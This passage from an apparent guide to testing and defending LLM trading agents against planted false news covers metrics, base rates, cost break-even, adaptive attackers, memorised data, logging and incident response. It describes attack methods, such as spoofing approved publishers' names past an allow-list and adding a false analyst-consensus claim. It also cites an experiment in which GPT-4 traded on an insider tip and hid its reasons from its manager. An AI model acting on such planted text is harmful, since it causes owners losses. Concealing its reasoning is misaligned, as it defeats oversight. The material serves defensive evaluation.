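Finally, the owner runs the defense at several thresholds and records the attack success rate and false-positive rate at each. The owner should use one set of news to choose the threshold for live use and another to measure the reported results. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of injection detectors, sets its threshold on the same harmless text it uses for scoring and acknowledges that this favors the detectors.

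### A shared harness and its reference points

Researchers can compare defenses only if they test them the same way. Wang and Saxena propose a harness, a program that puts any defense between the news feed and their small trading agent and replays the same attacks. The defense may use only the text, or it may also check other feeds and the agent's market data or limit order size. The harness calculates the attack success rate with the defense running, the false-positive rate, and a curve of how both change with the defense's threshold.

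For comparison, the undefended agent has a reported attack success rate of 61.7 percent and a false-positive rate of zero, since it blocks nothing. The team with an aggregator has a reported attack success rate of 9.5 percent and a false-positive rate of "≈0%".

That second false-positive rate is not convincing. It is zero because the aggregator team never blocks an item, but the team's trader may be just as reluctant to act on a true story as on a false one. The team was tested on genuine text in only eight decisions, all of which matched the single agent's. That result is compatible with a true error rate as high as 31 percent, and none of the eight decisions involved genuine breaking news.

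The two success rates also come from different tests. On the smaller test, where the aggregator's rate was 9.5 percent, the undefended agent's rate was 75 percent, which makes 75 percent the fairer figure for comparison.

The harness counts any changed decision as a successful attack, so it understates how much order caps help. Suppose a false report leads an agent that would normally hold to try to buy 150 shares, and a cap cuts the order to ten. The attack still counts as a full success, although the cap has removed most of the possible loss. A test of a cap should therefore also report the size of the position the attack caused.

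### One thousand decisions

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, each prompted by one news item, and five of the items are planted. Suppose also that a defense catches 80 percent of planted items and blocks 5 percent of genuine ones.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted items | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Genuine items | about 50 | about 945 | 995 |
| Total | about 54 | about 946 | 1,000 |

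Only four of the 54 blocked items, or 7 percent, are planted. The defense handles 949 items correctly, but letting every item through would be correct for 995, so overall accuracy is a useless score here. For half of the blocked items to be planted, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.4 percent.

Tests of real detectors show the same effect. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for planted commands, 89 percent of one detector's alerts were correct when a tenth of the items were attacks, but only 7 percent were correct when one item in 1,000 was an attack. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that scores a random attacked run higher than a random normal one 88 percent of the time. It still raised 12 false alerts for every true one when 2 percent of runs were attacks.

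The choice of genuine items matters as much as their number, because a test that uses only routine headlines will make the false-positive rate look too low. In *PIDS-Bench*, whenever the same detector's threshold was set to catch at least half of the attacks, it also flagged at least 15.5 percent of the harmless items chosen to resemble attacks.

### When the defense pays for itself

A defense with many false alarms can still be worthwhile if a false trade costs much more than a missed one. Let p be the share of items that are planted, c the share of those the defense catches, and b the share of genuine items it wrongly blocks. L is the average loss when a planted item gets through, and G is the average gain missed when the defense blocks a genuine one:

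expected cost per decision = p × (1 − c) × L + (1 − p) × b × G

Without a defense, the cost is p × L. The defense breaks even when the losses it prevents equal the gains it gives up:

L ÷ G = [(1 − p) × b] ÷ (p × c) = (0.995 × 0.05) ÷ (0.005 × 0.8) ≈ 12.4

The defense in this example therefore saves money overall if a false trade costs more than about 12 times what a blocked genuine report would have earned.

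Suppose the agent places $16,000 orders, and the stock falls 10 percent when a false report comes to light, so L is $1,600. An owner could set G at about $27, using the 0.17 percent that Wang estimated for trades on ordinary news. The ratio of L to G is then 59, well above the break-even point. This table compares four possible settings of the defense, with invented detection rates.

| Setting | Planted items caught | Genuine items blocked | Losses from false trades | Gains missed | Total cost |
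|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0 of 5 | 0 | $8,000 | $0 | $8,000 |
| Loose | 3 of 5 | 10 | $3,200 | $270 | $3,470 |
| Middle | 4 of 5 | 50 | $1,600 | $1,350 | $2,950 |
| Strict | 5 of 5 | 299 | $0 | $8,073 | $8,073 |

The strict setting stops every attack but costs more than no defense. A cap on order size would lower L and G in the same proportion, so it would reduce all the totals without changing which setting is best.

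Both averages are hard to estimate. G may be close to zero, since Wang's agents earned about as much without headlines as with them, and their decisions were no worse when he gave them news about the wrong company. But without headlines, their worst five-day loss was on average 0.8 percentage points larger. G should therefore include losses the agent could have avoided by reacting to true bad news.

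L can also be misleadingly small. The typical successful attack in Na and colleagues' tests cost the owner nothing, but a real attacker can choose a thinly traded stock and a day when the agent has cash to spend. An owner should repeat the calculation with L set to the largest loss the order limits allow.

The answer also depends on which genuine reports the defense blocks. A true report that lifts the stock 5 percent would earn $800 on a $16,000 order, half what the false one would lose. A defense that mostly blocks such reports would cost more than it saves. Holding a report for confirmation costs less than discarding it, because the owner misses only the price move during the wait.

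### Attackers who know the defense

Fixed attacks make a defense look better than it is, because they were written before the defense existed and are not adapted to it. Lu and Zhang's allow-list seemed to stop an attack completely until they put approved publishers' names on the same articles. Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern in published defenses against planted commands. Wang and Saxena wrote their false reports once and did not revise them to beat the agent, so an agent that scores well on their harness still needs testing against attacks adapted to it.

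In a better test, the attacker is someone who did not build the defense. That person gets a full description of the defense, a private copy of the agent and a fixed number of attempts, and may revise the attack after each one. The program that Liu and colleagues built for Bitcoin news could automate some of this, since it favors the kinds of edit that have worked before. The owner should report the result of the most successful attack as well as the average result. After fixing a weakness, the owner needs new attacks, because the old ones now test only whether that fix works.

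The tester should also keep some types of attack out of development. *Passing the Test You Trained On* uses two separate test sets, one with three types of planted command and another with five others. A defense that does well only on the first set has probably learned to recognize particular attacks.

Wang and Saxena tried one attack designed for a known defense, a team that debates before trading. They added a false claim that analysts agreed. This raised the attack's success rate from 97 to 100 percent against the debating team and from 83 to 100 percent against a single agent, so the claim was generally persuasive and had no special effect on debates. They didn't design an attack for the aggregator, the arrangement that had done best, so the 9.5 percent success rate against it may rise under such an attack.

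### How many trials a claim needs

Wang and Saxena's two most effective false reports changed the decision on all 15 stocks, but with a sample that small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 78 to 100 percent. If the true rate were 80 percent, all 15 attempts would still succeed about 3.5 percent of the time. Ten near-identical repetitions per stock do not narrow the interval much, because precision depends mainly on how many separate stocks, days and events the test covers.

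The same arithmetic limits what an owner can claim about a defense that has never failed. If no attack succeeds in n independent trials, the highest true success rate still compatible with that result, at 95 percent confidence, is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent trials, no successful attack | True success rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

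Comparing two defenses takes more trials than most owners expect. If 20 of 100 independent attacks succeed against one defense and 12 of another 100 succeed against the other, the two may still be equally good, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between equal defenses about one time in eight. Running both defenses on the same cases helps, because neither can benefit from an easier set.

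### Events the model remembers

Old news is convenient for testing because it is already known which reports were true, but the model's training data may include that information. When Wang and Saxena replayed the false 2013 AP post, Gemini 3.5 Flash usually held its shares if the post named Barack Obama, as the original did, but nearly always sold if it said "the President". A test that used only the original wording would have overstated the agent's resistance to false reports.

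Memorized training data can also distort the false-positive rate. A model that has memorized an executive's real resignation may readily accept the old report, though it would have required confirmation when the news broke. Both rates would then look better in the test than in use.

This knowledge extends well beyond famous events. Without giving GPT-5.6 Luna any data, Wang asked it how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It named the correct direction 75 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always guessing the more common direction. The correlation between its ranking and the real one was 0.69. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

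Test data should therefore come from after the model maker's stated cutoff. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of how to record what trading agents do, cite an audit in which the 2026 models' knowledge ended three to six months before the stated date, so the stated date is the more cautious choice. The owner should also switch off live web search during the test, or the agent can look up what happened next.

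When a test must use older data, the tester can change names and dates, but this is an imperfect fix for the memory problem. According to Ren and colleagues, models have worked out hidden company names and dates from small clues, and telling them to ignore later knowledge did not work. Removing names also takes away information the agent would normally use. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites evidence that this loss can harm forecasts more than the memory problem does. Running each case with both real and changed names, as Wang does, at least shows how much the names matter.

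### What to log

Once the agent is trading, the owner needs records good enough to reconstruct any order without relying on the agent's own explanation. Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of record. For a retail agent, these matter most:

| Record | What the owner can check with it |
|---|---|
| Original item, source and arrival time | Whether the publisher really carried it |
| Each memory note and the item behind it | Which later decisions used a false report |
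| Model version, prompt and settings | Whether a different answer comes from a different model |
| Source checks, blocked items and approvals | Why the software allowed the order |
| Broker's confirmation | What the account actually bought or sold |

The agent must not be able to edit these records. Its stated reasons are also worth saving, but only as claims to check. In one experiment the survey cites, GPT-4 acted as a trader, used an insider tip in most runs and usually hid the real reason for its trades from its manager.

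Ren and colleagues illustrate a review with a fictional case. On day 1, an agent reads an altered headline about an upgrade of Nvidia and saves a favorable note. It buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and orders another 1,000 on day 5. A loss on day 9 prompts a review, which uses the records to trace both purchases to the headline and finds that the headline was never in the original feed. The records also show that a bond trade made on day 4 was unrelated. The broker's statement lists 2,800 shares rather than the 3,000 the agent had counted, because part of the second order was never filled. None of the studies in the survey kept all the records needed to reconstruct a decision like this.

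### Signs that planted text got through

Losses are an unreliable sign of an attack because many altered decisions lose no money at first. The owner should review every order that relied on an unconfirmed report, plus a random sample of the rest. Warning signs include a publisher's correction, a story missing from the outlet it names, and a sudden change in how often or what the agent trades. If the agent's record of its holdings differs from the broker's, the owner should investigate the same day. TradeTrap describes a test in which tampering with an agent's record of its own account led to a 61 percent portfolio loss without triggering the risk controls.

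The owner can test whether a suspicious item caused an order by replaying the decision several times with the item and several times without it. Repetition is necessary because models don't always make the same decision on identical inputs. Ren and colleagues cite tests in which leading models did so only 50 to 96 percent of the time. If the agent buys in nine of ten replays with the item and one of ten without it, the item very probably caused the order.

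### Halting, cleaning up and reporting

Wang and Saxena cite a survey by Wolters Kluwer in which 72 percent of US banks lacked an emergency stop for AI models or a procedure for reporting failures. A retail owner probably has neither, and should write down the steps before an incident. The following order extends the recovery steps Wang and Saxena recommend:

1. The owner cuts off the agent's access to the broker and cancels its open orders, without asking the model and without automatically selling what it holds.
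2. The owner copies the agent's memory, logs and settings before changing anything, since cleaning up first would destroy the evidence.
3. The owner traces the false item to every note, summary and order that used it.
4. The owner deletes those notes and moves any doubtful ones to a quarantine that the agent cannot read.
5. The owner replays the affected days with clean data, compares the decisions and decides by hand what to do with each position.
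6. The agent restarts with smaller order limits and stricter confirmation rules.

The owner should report the incident as soon as they have copied the evidence, because other agents may still be reading the same item. The broker needs to know about any disputed orders, and the platform or data vendor can remove the false text. If the text seems designed to move a stock, the owner should also report it to the securities regulator. A useful report includes the original item, its link and arrival time, and the orders that followed.

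### When to test again

The agent needs a new test after any change to the model, the prompt, a feed, a tool or the order limits, and after any incident in which planted text gets past the defenses. That text should be added to the test set, along with several variations.

Ren and colleagues warn that companies update the models they host, so the version an owner tested may not be the one now trading. A small weekly check can catch this. The owner reruns a few dozen decisions from the frozen baseline and compares the number that change with the random variation measured at the start. If clearly more have changed than that variation would explain, the agent should stop trading until it passes the full test again.
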